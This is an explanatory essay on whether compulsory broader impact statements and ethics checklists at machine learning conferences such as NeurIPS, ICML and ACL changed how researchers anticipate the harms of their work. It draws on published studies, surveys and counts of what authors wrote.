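# Do required impact statements change how AI researchers anticipate harm?

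## What are impact statement requirements meant to do?

An impact statement requirement makes people describe the likely effects of their work before it is published, funded or approved. In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings in artificial intelligence, required every author to add a section on the paper's possible effects on society, both good and bad. This section became known as the broader impact statement.

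The older model comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) was the first national law of its kind. It requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement (EIS) before they carry out or permit a major project with significant environmental effects. The EIS predicts those effects and compares alternatives. Many countries have since adopted some version of the wider procedure, environmental impact assessment (EIA), in which officials predict effects, consult on them and weigh them before approving a project. EIA has been in use for more than half a century, long enough for researchers to check forecasts against what happened, while the conference rules are six years old.

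### How a paper gets into a machine learning conference

Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but the machine learning papers that count most appear at a few annual conferences: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and, for work on language, the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Hiring committees and employers treat acceptances there as a measure of a researcher, so a doctoral student may plan a year around one deadline. This gives organisers unusual leverage, because thousands of people will meet whatever conditions they set for submission. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports over 9,400 full submissions to NeurIPS in 2020, after growth of roughly 40% a year.

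Other researchers decide which of these papers to accept through peer review. The timetable in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) is typical. Authors submitted anonymous papers of up to eight pages by June 5. Each reviewer took four to six papers, wrote reviews in July and scored every paper from 1 to 10. Authors replied in August, reviewers discussed the replies under a more senior "area chair", and the program chairs, who run the selection, announced decisions in late September. Authors could not submit a revised paper during this process. The research was already finished when reviewers read about its possible harms in July.

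### The proposal of 2018

In March 2018, members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger computer scientists within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), urged peer reviewers to require that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Their blog post was later reposted as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). Researchers already advertised the positive impacts of their work, so in practice the proposal meant requiring them to discuss the negative ones.

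They complained that computer scientists justified their work by its benefits while the news reported its harms, such as lost privacy, fake video and threatened jobs. They compared the field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of a treatment and ignored its side effects. Brent Hecht, the lead author, was blunter in a speech that July. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) quoted him comparing computing researchers who ignore such harms to people in the oil and tobacco industries, who can tell their grandchildren that they were just doing their jobs.

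Hecht and colleagues had two replies to authors who might object that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technique. First, authors already make forecasts when they claim benefits, so a balanced account only makes existing uncertainty explicit. Second, many harms were predictable, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on employment. The first reply seems sound, but the second is weaker because its examples are harms that had become well known by 2018, and nobody counted the predicted harms that never occurred.

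Their definition of "reasonable" has a related weakness. As a first threshold, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. An author who does so is reporting a known problem, which has some value but falls short of anticipation, if anticipation means identifying a plausible harm before it happens, specifically enough that someone could act on it.

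The proposal's penalties are milder than its tone suggests. Under the proposal, reviewers of grant applications should be very critical of work likely to do net harm, since taxpayers would be funding research that hurts them. Conferences should still publish a sound paper even when its authors and reviewers agree that it will do more harm than good, but the profession should count a pattern of such work against the researcher in hiring and promotion, much as it does plagiarism. Conferences should reject a sound paper only if it fails to discuss its possible harms. In one example, reviewers turn down a paper that predicts illness from behavioural or social media data because it never discusses privacy or discrimination.

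Besides better writing about impacts, Hecht and colleagues expected researchers to alter the technologies themselves, study remedies, support regulation and read more social science. They also foresaw boilerplate, standard text that would fit almost any other project equally well. They discouraged it, but thought even boilerplate would improve on a literature in which papers "almost never consider negative impacts at all". In *Embracing Critical Voices*, the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews recalled that the ACM later disbanded the academy, and noted that conferences such as NeurIPS had applied its idea.

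### What NeurIPS required in 2020

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and "future societal consequences". Authors were to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said reviewers would check whether a paper addressed broader impact adequately, but would not reject it "solely" on that section. In the call for papers, the organisers reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for instance if its main purpose was harm or injury. These rules are compatible in principle, since only the second concerns the ethics of the work itself. The review form also kept them separate. One question asked whether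 the broader impact section was adequate, and another let reviewers flag a submission that raised an ethical concern. NeurIPS told reviewers to keep their scores independent of this flag. If the area chair agreed with the flag, specialist ethics reviewers read the paper. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) reports an organiser's statement that final acceptance then depended on the ethics reviewers' approval.

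The separation may have seemed less clear to authors, since a frank account of how someone could misuse a method is also likely to attract an ethics flag, while a vague one carries no penalty. The organisers also made it easier to be vague. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the discussion was not applicable, and NeurIPS offered them a ready-made sentence: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". It gave other authors sentence openings to complete.

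### The rules since then

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs for 2021, explained that authors had asked for both more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the section with a checklist of yes, no or not-applicable questions, with optional short justifications, on topics from code to societal harm. Authors could now discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, so it has since competed with results for space. The chairs also promised to instruct reviewers to reward candour about harms and not punish it, which suggests they had seen that frank statements could count against a paper.

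The current rule is looser about form but, in one respect, stricter about content. NeurIPS (2026) does not require a section titled "broader impacts", though authors should still consider negative effects. Its reviewer handbook lists failure to discuss a method's dual-use implications (its potential for harmful as well as legitimate use) as an example of a clear ethics concern, and lets the chair decide whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper.

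Other conferences borrowed from NeurIPS. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, written for the ACL's 2022 North American meeting, drew largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, and ICML (2023) based its paper guidelines on the 2022 version. ICML has since moved towards a separate statement, which its 2024 and 2025 rules both mention. For 2026, ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors for "a reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their work. It does not require them to address speculative uses of general-purpose methods comprehensively, an exemption that could cover much of machine learning. ICLR has a Code of Ethics intended to encourage reflection on wider impacts, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the ACL conferences, allows an optional section on ethical considerations.

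| Conference and year | What authors supply | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2020 | Broader impact statement, outside the page limit | No rejection on the statement alone; rejection possible on ethical grounds |
| NeurIPS 2021, per Beygelzimer and colleagues | Checklist; discussion of harms anywhere, inside the page limit | "No" is an acceptable answer to some questions |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Checklist; no separate section required | Rejection on ethical grounds "in extreme cases" |
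| ICML, 2023 | Guidelines with a question on negative societal impacts | Reviewers weigh the guidelines as one factor |
| ICML, 2024 to 2026 | Impact statement | Reviewers can raise an ethics flag |
| NAACL, 2022 | Checklist | Without it, a paper cannot appear |
| ACL Rolling Review, current rules | Checklist; optional ethics section, outside the page limit | Rejection without review for systematic failure to answer |
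| ICLR, 2027 | Compulsory section on the authors' own use of AI; Code of Ethics on wider impacts | The code offers principles and is not "prescriptive" |

### Four effects a requirement could have

People who ask whether impact statements "work" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The least demanding aim of an impact statement requirement is to get a statement written. Researchers can check whether this happened just by counting and reading statements, and several have done so for 2020.

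A second possible effect is that authors foresee more harms. The text of a statement is weak evidence of this, because an author may list only dangers already well known in the field, or may foresee another and leave it out because an employer would object. Better evidence would come from comparing the harms that similar researchers identify with and without the requirement, or from checking the harms they named against those that later appeared.

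A researcher who anticipates harm may then change the work itself by withdrawing a dataset, restricting the release of a model, adding a safeguard or abandoning the project. To show this effect, someone has to document the change and trace it to the requirement. Abandoned projects are the hardest to find because they never become papers.

Finally, the requirements may reduce harm, which is presumably their purpose. Showing this would require evidence of fewer or less severe injuries than would otherwise have happened. That takes years of records and some way to separate one paper's effect from the effects of everything else that went into a product.

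All but the first of these claims require a comparison with what would have happened without the rule, which most studies struggle to make. NeurIPS imposed its requirement on everyone at once in 2020, so there was no exempt group that year. Researchers can compare 2020 with 2019, but public concern about AI and the number of authors were also growing. Comparing NeurIPS with another conference is not much better, since many of the same people submit to both and pick up the same habits. Where a statement is optional, the people who write one were probably already thinking about harm.

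In a 2024 experiment, NeurIPS let authors use a language model to check their checklist answers before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reported qualitative evidence that this helped some authors improve their papers, but noted that changes to the submissions "cannot be causally attributed" to the tool.

NeurIPS program chairs could test an impact statement requirement by applying it to a random half of submissions. They already run randomised experiments on reviewing regularly, and for 2026 NeurIPS planned one in which every reviewer may use a language model on some papers and not on others. Researchers could learn a lot from an impact statement trial about foresight and something about changes to the work, but almost nothing about harm, which occurs long after the conference.

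### What researchers predicted in 2021

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest early list of things to look for. Most of it is prediction, by analogy with older rules. Part of it is observation, because they finished it in February 2021, two months after the first conference under the rule. They mention, for example, referees who complained on social media about poor statements.

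One argument for requiring impact statements is that researchers know the limits of their own techniques and can therefore spot some applications and failures before anyone else. Early warning would give regulators time to respond and let other researchers look for remedies or change direction. Over the years, the habit of reflection might lead a new generation of researchers to choose different projects. Read together, the statements would also show where researchers agree and disagree about risks.

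Prunkl and colleagues give a longer list of dangers. Statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. Researchers might resent the task, or conclude that one paragraph is enough to cover a subject that social scientists spend careers studying. The debate might split the field along political lines. A statement that understates the risks might also falsely reassure readers. If so, a bad statement can be worse than none, which conflicts with the view of Hecht and colleagues that even boilerplate is better than nothing.

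Their analogies give some reason for pessimism. Ethics boards for research on human subjects have a narrower job than foreseeing societal consequences, yet their decisions vary widely. Research funders offer a closer parallel. In a British experiment described by Owen and Goldberg and cited by Prunkl and colleagues, applicants for nanoscience funding had to list the environmental, health, societal and other risks of their projects. Very few addressed environmental effects and none addressed future societal ones. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was one small pilot in another field, but applicants had to address harm directly, which funders seldom require.

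Ethics boards and funders intervene before research starts, whereas a conference like NeurIPS reviews it after it is finished. Prunkl and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect the requirement to change papers more than projects, at least until researchers start considering the statement when they choose their next topic.

Several of their explanations for failure can be tested directly. If deadlines are to blame, authors will spend little time on a section that barely affects acceptance. If employers are to blame, company researchers will dwell on minor risks more than academics do. They also warned that overly prescriptive instructions could produce boilerplate, and that too little help could produce poor statements. NeurIPS arguably made both mistakes in 2020, when it gave theorists a ready-made sentence to use and offered everyone else only a few links.

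## What did AI researchers write when a statement was compulsory?

Nearly every author complied, and most statements were about a paragraph long. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. The median statement was 138 words long and the mean was 169, or about seven sentences, which is close to the 191 words of a sample statement NeurIPS had shown authors. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

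Ashurst and colleagues counted about 10% of papers (185) as effectively opting out. They assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones. They found 74 of these hard to classify, such as one that said only that the method "brings risk", and counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. Counting none of them would have made the share 7%, and counting all of them would have made it 11%. Even 11% may be an underestimate, since a statement can be longer than 60 words and still avoid the question.

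Opting out depended heavily on the subject, as these figures from Ashurst and colleagues show:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

This is roughly what one would hope to see from honest answers, because a proof about an algorithm's running time is less obviously harmful than a hiring tool. It is more surprising that three quarters of the theorists wrote something, since NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. Some differences among applied papers are harder to explain. Statements averaged 265 words in health papers but only 166 in computer vision papers, although facial recognition is a computer vision technology.

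The type of employer made little visible difference to whether researchers opted out of the statement. They did so in 11% of purely academic papers and 7% of purely corporate ones, but the second figure rests on eight opt-outs. These rates are also a poor test of the suspicion that company researchers would dwell on minor risks, since a researcher can do that in a statement of any length.

In the version of their paper published in 2022, Ashurst and colleagues noted that the length of a statement reveals nothing about its content or quality. For example, one statement on medical imaging, reproduced with nine others on the Stanford human-computer interaction group's web page *AI Broader Impact Statements*, has more than 300 words, about twice the average. It describes how long doctors take to outline lesions by hand, how often they disagree, and how an automatic method could help, but it doesn't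 mention any way the method could hurt a patient.

### Counting words and reading them

Ashurst and colleagues counted words to find out whether authors gave harms as much attention as benefits. They took synonyms for "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation" from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and counted how often each appeared without a negation. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. About 90% of statements had at least one positive word and 80% had at least one negative word. The gap was wider between strengths and limitations, with 60% of statements containing a word for strength and 37% containing one for limitation.

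Ashurst and colleagues call these counts "a crude proxy". An author who says a method could be used in healthcare probably means this as a benefit, but may not use any word for "positive". The counts can also miss harms, for instance when an author warns of surveillance without calling it negative. They can include irrelevant uses too, because both words have technical meanings in machine learning, as in "false negative" or "positive definite matrix". Nor do the counts show how fully an author discussed harm, since a single negative word could come from a careful page on misuse or from half a sentence.

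The results look less encouraging when people read the statements. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, examined 91 of the 2020 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make models fail and of defences against them. At least two of the researchers read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 88 papers with a statement, 45 (51%) discussed a negative impact, compared with the 80% with a negative word in the full set. The subfield may explain part of the difference, since people who build defences may see only good in them. The readers also found that 58 of the 88 statements mainly restated the paper's conclusions or its plans for future work, which a word count would miss.

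More sophisticated software does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Concept Induction* (2024), researchers ran BERTopic, a program that groups texts by their vocabulary, on a set of the 2020 statements. It produced just two topics. One, with the keywords "learning, work, data", covered 93.3% of the statements. The other had the keywords "societal, consequences, foreseeable", which all appear in the sentence that NeurIPS had offered to authors with nothing to report, so the program may have separated out little except that boilerplate.

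The same researchers had built a tool that uses language models to sort texts by idea. It did better, finding 14 distinct concepts, including privacy and adversarial attacks, but it often put individual statements under the wrong concept. When a person checked a sample of its labels for four concepts, only about 61% of the statements assigned to a concept belonged there. Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a serious discussion of harm.

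### What the statements were about

Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) coded a sample of 300 statements by theme, looking at which areas of life they discussed, how specific and certain they were, and what remedies they proposed. Ashurst and colleagues report that, among the main topics, 24% of the sample discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment, 10% interpretability (whether people can understand a model's decisions) and 6% labour. Word counts for all 1,898 papers are consistent with this, as "bias" or "biases" appears 641 times and "privacy" 403 times.

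These percentages cover benefits as well as harms, because Nanayakkara and colleagues coded both. Some themes probably consist largely of benefits. Researchers who write about robustness, for example, usually promise more of it. The environment theme may also mix the two, since the tool in *Concept Induction* picked out "energy conservation" as one of the positive effects that authors claimed. So the share who warned that their own work might damage the environment was probably below 10%. Albert and colleagues, who counted only negative impacts, found environmental harm in 5 of their 88 statements, although most papers in that subfield need a great deal of computing power.

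The 6% figure for labour is surprisingly low, given that Hecht and colleagues had treated the effect of driverless vehicles on employment as easy to predict. Many NeurIPS papers have no direct connection to anyone's job, so the low figure is not necessarily a failure. Still, it suggests that researchers drew mainly on concerns already studied in their own field, such as bias, robustness and privacy, and much less on the concerns of people outside it.

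Only 5 of the 88 statements that Albert and colleagues read considered the ethics of carrying out the research, as opposed to how someone might later use it. In 62 of the 88, the authors treated making a system harder to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. But a surveillance system that is harder to fool is worse for the people trying to evade it. A few authors acknowledged that the value of robustness depends on who uses the system.

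These totals don't show how widely authors varied in precision. Among the statements that Stanford HCI reproduces, the most specific comes from a paper on image editing. Its authors worried about people "posing generated images as real photographs", so they ran an existing detector on their own fakes. It caught more than 90% of them on average. They added that detection can get worse when someone compresses, rescans or deliberately disguises an image. This counts as anticipating harm because it would help a website screening for these fakes decide which detector to try and when to distrust it.

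At the other extreme, a paper on self-distillation (training a neural network on its own predictions) describes the benefits at length, then acknowledges that a poor choice of starting assumptions could introduce bias, "potentially causing issues of fairness and privacy". It does not specify whose privacy is at risk or how the method would endanger it. Much the same sentence would fit hundreds of other papers on training neural networks, yet anyone sorting statements by theme could reasonably file it under both bias and privacy, alongside far better ones.

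Many statements fall between the two. Researchers who developed a method for measuring how closely two pieces of data are related warned that "people with bad intentions can use our framework" to find records linked to private attributes. They described a real mechanism for harm but named no likely victim and proposed no safeguard. Another group noted that their problem dated from 1933 and concluded that "we don't anticipate any new societal impacts or ethical aspects". A small improvement to an old method may add very little risk, but NeurIPS had asked about consequences whether or not they were new. Stanford HCI chose these examples to demonstrate software, so they show the range of what authors wrote but not how common each kind of statement was.

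### How much effort authors put in

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) used an anonymous questionnaire to ask researchers about the experience. Both worked at Element AI, a Montreal company, and they circulated the questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Of the 50 people who answered, 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

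Among those who had submitted, 83.8% wrote the statement with their co-authors and without outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Almost half said it was not challenging. The short times fit what Prunkl and colleagues predicted for authors facing a deadline.

Most respondents also believed that the statement hardly mattered. More than 75% of those who had submitted thought reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Yet 43.2% were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate. The stakes were indeed low, at least for the typical paper. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers sent 13 of that year's more than 9,400 submissions to their ethics advisers and rejected four of the 13.

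Opinions of the requirement varied widely. Some supporters valued the thinking more than the resulting text, and one said that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Some theorists objected that they were being asked to speculate about applications too remote to predict, and other critics felt unqualified. One saw the requirement as another burden on overworked people, and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." When Abuhamad and Rheault asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 56% said no and 44% said yes, a difference of six people. A respondent could dislike the framing and still want authors to discuss harm in some other way.

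All these percentages come from 50 people who chose to answer. People with strong feelings about a new rule are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and nobody knows how many saw the link and ignored it. The survey started as a discussion inside Element AI, so some respondents may have been colleagues of the people who ran it. Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether the respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general, and they warned that the sample might be too small for some of their comparisons.

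A larger survey suggests that the critics may not have been typical, though it predates the rule. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 524 who replied (17%) were self-selected too, but they came from a defined list, and the questions covered AI governance broadly. Of these, 59% supported "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of doing harm. The two surveys may not conflict, since it is easier to support a review of other people's risky papers than to write a paragraph about one's own just before a deadline.

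### What the texts cannot show

The requirement clearly changed what researchers wrote. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports a close reading of 100 machine learning papers published before the rule, which gives a rough idea of earlier habits. One paper discussed negative impacts, another mentioned the possibility, and the other 98 didn't refer to any. Even the 51% that Albert and colleagues found in their subfield is an increase too large for differences between the two samples to explain.

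None of the three main studies measured what authors had in mind before NeurIPS asked for a statement, so they can't show whether researchers also foresaw more. Suppose an author writes that a face recognition method could help the police track protesters. The published sentence would be the same whether the question made her think of this for the first time, she had known it for years but never had a section of a paper to say it in, or she had picked it up that week from a colleague's draft.

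The survey respondents who found the task easy may have thought about the consequences long beforehand, or they may not have thought very hard.

Ashurst and colleagues also had access only to accepted papers, about a fifth of those submitted, so their data don't include the statements in the rest.

The best evidence about whether the rule changed how researchers think comes from respondents who told Abuhamad and Rheault that the exercise had made people reflect. This direct testimony deserves some weight, but they don't report how many people said this or give an example of a harm that a respondent noticed only because of the rule. To learn more, someone would have had to ask authors in 2019 to list the possible harms of their current projects, and then ask again in 2020.

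### Was one year a fair test?

The requirement's defenders argue that its first year proves little. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had little warning or guidance, and that a field needs time to develop good practice. Prunkl and colleagues had already complained that NeurIPS never explained exactly what the statements were for, though they thought problems like this could be overcome. The conference might have wanted to raise awareness, catch unethical papers or start a debate, and each aim calls for a different kind of text.

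The statements themselves are good evidence that researchers were confused about what to write. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors discussed only benefits, possibly because funding bodies use "broader impacts" to ask for exactly that. Some described effects on their own research field and ignored society. Others considered only immediate effects, in one case those of the next six months. Some wrote about whether other scientists could reproduce their results, and others worked through the four bullet points in the official template one by one. In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, 92% of respondents said that examples of statements would have helped them most.

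By a second year, authors would have had almost 1,900 examples, but it is debatable whether these would have improved the statements. One respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma" because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". Some authors had already followed the template very closely, which gives this fear some support because it suggests that authors will adopt whatever structure they are given.

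The defenders are right that the 2020 results cannot show that compulsory statements are bound to fail, but their case is weaker on incentives. Better guidance helps people who want to write a good statement, but most respondents who spent under an hour on theirs had their papers accepted anyway, and a second year under the same rules would have rewarded them again. Ashurst and colleagues largely concede this, writing that in many ways the process "incentivised minimal engagement", and they wanted better incentives as well as better instructions.

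Researchers could have tested part of the argument about guidance with the 2020 papers. Before the deadline, Ashurst, Prunkl and several others had published an unofficial guide to writing the statements. If a lack of guidance was the problem, authors who used the guide should have written more specific statements than similar authors who did not. Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Abuhamad and Rheault made that comparison. NeurIPS made the statements compulsory only in 2020, and far fewer authors wrote one afterwards.

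## What happened when the statement became optional or a checklist answer?

When NeurIPS stopped requiring a broader impact statement, most authors stopped writing one. Ashurst and colleagues found that about 90% of papers in 2020 had made a real attempt at a statement. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of the 2,334 papers in the 2021 proceedings, or 32.9%.

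This is the closest thing to an experiment that the conference rules have produced. NeurIPS changed what it asked for from one year to the next, while the field and many of the authors stayed much the same. A change in researchers' attitudes would not easily explain such a large drop in twelve months, so most of those who wrote a statement in 2020 probably did so because they had to.

It was a rough experiment, though, because NeurIPS changed several things at once. The organisers dropped the separate section, counted any discussion towards the page limit, and asked only about negative impacts. They still made every author answer a checklist question on the subject, so the comparison is between having to write a paragraph and being allowed to answer in a word.

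### How comparable are the two years?

Because authors could now discuss impacts anywhere in a paper, Liu and colleagues wrote a program to find the passages. It searched for five phrases ("broader impact", "broad impact", "societal impact", "social impact" and "negative impact") and copied everything from the first match to the next section heading. The program would have missed a warning that a method could help a government track dissidents if the paper used none of the five phrases.

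To check for such misses, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of impact. With so small a sample, the program could still have missed a discussion in as many as 22% of the 1,566 papers, at 95% confidence, but that would raise the total only to about 48%. The program could also have counted too many papers, because a completed checklist attached to a paper contains the words "societal impact" whatever the answer. Liu and colleagues compared the program's output with the original text of 72 papers, which should have revealed this error if it were common.

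The change of wording probably matters more. In 2020, an author who could think only of benefits could still write a full statement, but in 2021 the same author had no reason to write anything. In the one subfield that Albert and colleagues read closely, only about half of the 2020 papers discussed a negative impact. If that subfield was typical, discussion of harm fell from about half of all papers to less than a third, a much smaller drop than in the headline figures.

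The page limit is a weaker explanation, because NeurIPS had raised it to make room for the checklist topics and gave accepted papers another page. Authors could also use the supplementary material, as 28.9% of those who discussed impacts did. The limit may still have made their discussions shorter. The median discussion in the main text was 113 words, compared with 136 to 138 in 2020 (depending on the source), even though authors who chose to discuss impacts might be expected to write more than those required to.

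The 2021 figure still looks high compared with the years before the rule. *Automating Ambiguity* found that only 2 papers in 100 from that period mentioned negative impacts. Some authors may have kept a habit from the compulsory year, or the checklist question or growing public concern may have prompted them. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Whose job is it to prevent the harm?

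Liu and colleagues then read a random 30% of the discussions, 231 in all, and coded what the authors wrote. The categories overlap.

| What authors did | Statements | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed benefits, though NeurIPS had asked about harms | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong task | 41 | 18% |
| Warned about malicious users | 33 | 14% |
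| Proposed a mitigation | 26 | 11% |
| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 7.8% |
| Carried out a mitigation | 5 | 2.2% |

These authors had chosen to write about harm, but few treated it as something they could act on. Many traced it to causes outside the paper, such as criminals or biased data, and left others to fix it. Some told practitioners to take "care" without explaining what to be careful about. Others deferred the problem to future work. Still others argued that their paper only shared the problems of its subfield. One paper on clustering, the sorting of data into groups, acknowledged that such methods have "potential issues with fairness and privacy" but predicted no harm "beyond what is already known".

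Liu and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to take responsibility. The clustering example supports them, since the same sentence would suit any other clustering paper. Some of their other examples seem more useful than they acknowledge. The developers of a method for removing noise from images warned that it may fail if the noise does not follow the statistical pattern they had assumed. This warning places the danger in other people's use of the method, but it also tells them when not to rely on it.

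The proposed mitigations varied just as widely. One group's method could leak patients' data when hospitals train a model together, and the group listed network settings that would reduce the risk. Another group feared that its algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them. It proposed only that the method should not be available for harmful purposes, and didn't say who would prevent this or how.

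Even the five mitigations that authors carried out are weak evidence that the question changed anyone's research. In one, the authors named the environmental damage from training large models as a harm and offered their faster algorithm as the remedy. A faster algorithm is worth publishing anyway, so they may well have developed it first and called it a mitigation later. If the sample is representative, about 17 of the 2,334 papers accepted in 2021 reported a mitigation that their authors had carried out.

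Liu and colleagues suggest that statements like these could cause some harm, because researchers who describe the consequences as outside their control may come to believe it more strongly. This is possible, but the statements may just record what the researchers already believed, and Liu and colleagues did not interview any of them. They also did not apply the same coding to the 2020 statements, so it remains unclear whether volunteers wrote better statements than researchers who were required to write one.

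### Optional and compulsory statements in AI music research

In 2024 the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which runs a conference on the computer analysis of music, offered authors an optional extra page for ethics that did not count towards the page limit. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, found that 37 of the 133 published papers (28%) used it. This is a different field, but the share is close to the one at NeurIPS in 2021, which is a further reason to doubt that NeurIPS authors left out statements mainly for lack of space.

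Only 29 of the 37 papers discussed consequences, or 22% of all the papers. Six of the others reported only that an ethics board had approved the project, and two reported no ethical issues or just described where their data came from. Of the 29, 13 mentioned copyright infringement, 8 mentioned the loss of work for musicians and others in the industry, and only 3 mentioned the climate. Lost work came up in a much larger share of these papers than of the 2020 NeurIPS statements, 6% of which discussed labour, perhaps because it is easy to see whose jobs a music generator might affect.

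Barnett and colleagues also looked at New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), a conference that requires the statement. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, machine learning or neural networks, 49 included a statement. Most were a single paragraph that kept to the exact wording of the instructions, and few discussed anything beyond funding and participant recruitment.

Barnett and colleagues count this as formulaic, but the authors were following NIME's instructions, which list funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, and cover everything else with a general phrase at the end. Several NIME authors discussed ethics at more length elsewhere in their papers. Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to make the extra page compulsory and to publish good examples with the rule. Their NIME results suggest that nearly everyone would then write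 something, but that authors would write about harm to society only if the instructions listed it.

Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen contained some kind of ethics statement. Only 2 of those 13 mentioned copyright, compared with 13 of the 29 at ISMIR, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging the issue. One group disclosed that it had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify, then used its ethics statement to argue that the law exempted it. This pattern fits the prediction by Prunkl and colleagues that employers would influence what researchers admit. However, the numbers are small, and Barnett and colleagues picked 9 of the 25 papers themselves.

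### What does "not applicable" mean?

A checklist requires less than a statement does, and its answers are harder to interpret. According to the current NeurIPS form, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reproduces, the conference will reject without review any paper that lacks a checklist, but it generally will not reject a paper for a "no" or "not applicable" (N/A) answer. Authors must justify every answer in a sentence or two. On this form, N/A can mean that the question does not apply to the paper or that the information is not available.

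An N/A on the checklist can also stand in for a "no". NeurIPS now asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers N/A, then explains that it discusses positive impacts but not negative ones because its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. The explanation is candid, but it describes a "no", so a count of the checklist answers alone would group this paper with those to which the question doesn't apply.

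The same problem affects the largest study of checklist answers so far. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected the forms for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major language processing conference, and concentrated on the 1,809 papers in the main track. The form has 23 items, including the mandatory question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In 53% of the papers, the authors did not answer yes.

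Jinnath and Zhao describe this as authors "dismissing" the risks, which is too strong. They do not report the share of N/A answers, but they count 223 "no" answers, or about 12% of papers. If that count is complete, the other 41% or so marked N/A or left the box empty. An author who marks N/A may have thought about the risks and found none, or may not have thought about them at all. Even authors who answer "no" are only admitting that their paper lacks a discussion, not claiming that the work is safe.

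Jinnath and Zhao found that some of the 47% who answered yes pointed to a "Limitations" section that covered only technical details. They don't say how many did this, but the share of papers with a real discussion of risk must be somewhat below 47%. *ConfReady* (2025), which introduced a tool to help authors fill in these checklists, also cites earlier evidence that the answers do not always match the papers.

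### Short answers and contradictions

Jinnath and Zhao also examined the reasons authors gave for answering "no". Of 2,074 such answers in the main track, 213 had no explanation and 721 had an explanation of ten words or fewer. They give the combined share as 44.9% and call these justifications poor or in bad faith. Most of the 2,074 answers had nothing to do with harm, because they came from the whole form, which included questions about software licences, statistics and authors' use of AI assistants.

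Length is also a poor guide to quality. Jinnath and Zhao partly concede this when they note that a ten-word answer could be adequate. One of their examples of a proper explanation, for an author who had not discussed licensing, is "The artifacts are used with their original license." That sentence has eight words, so it would be inadequate under their own rule.

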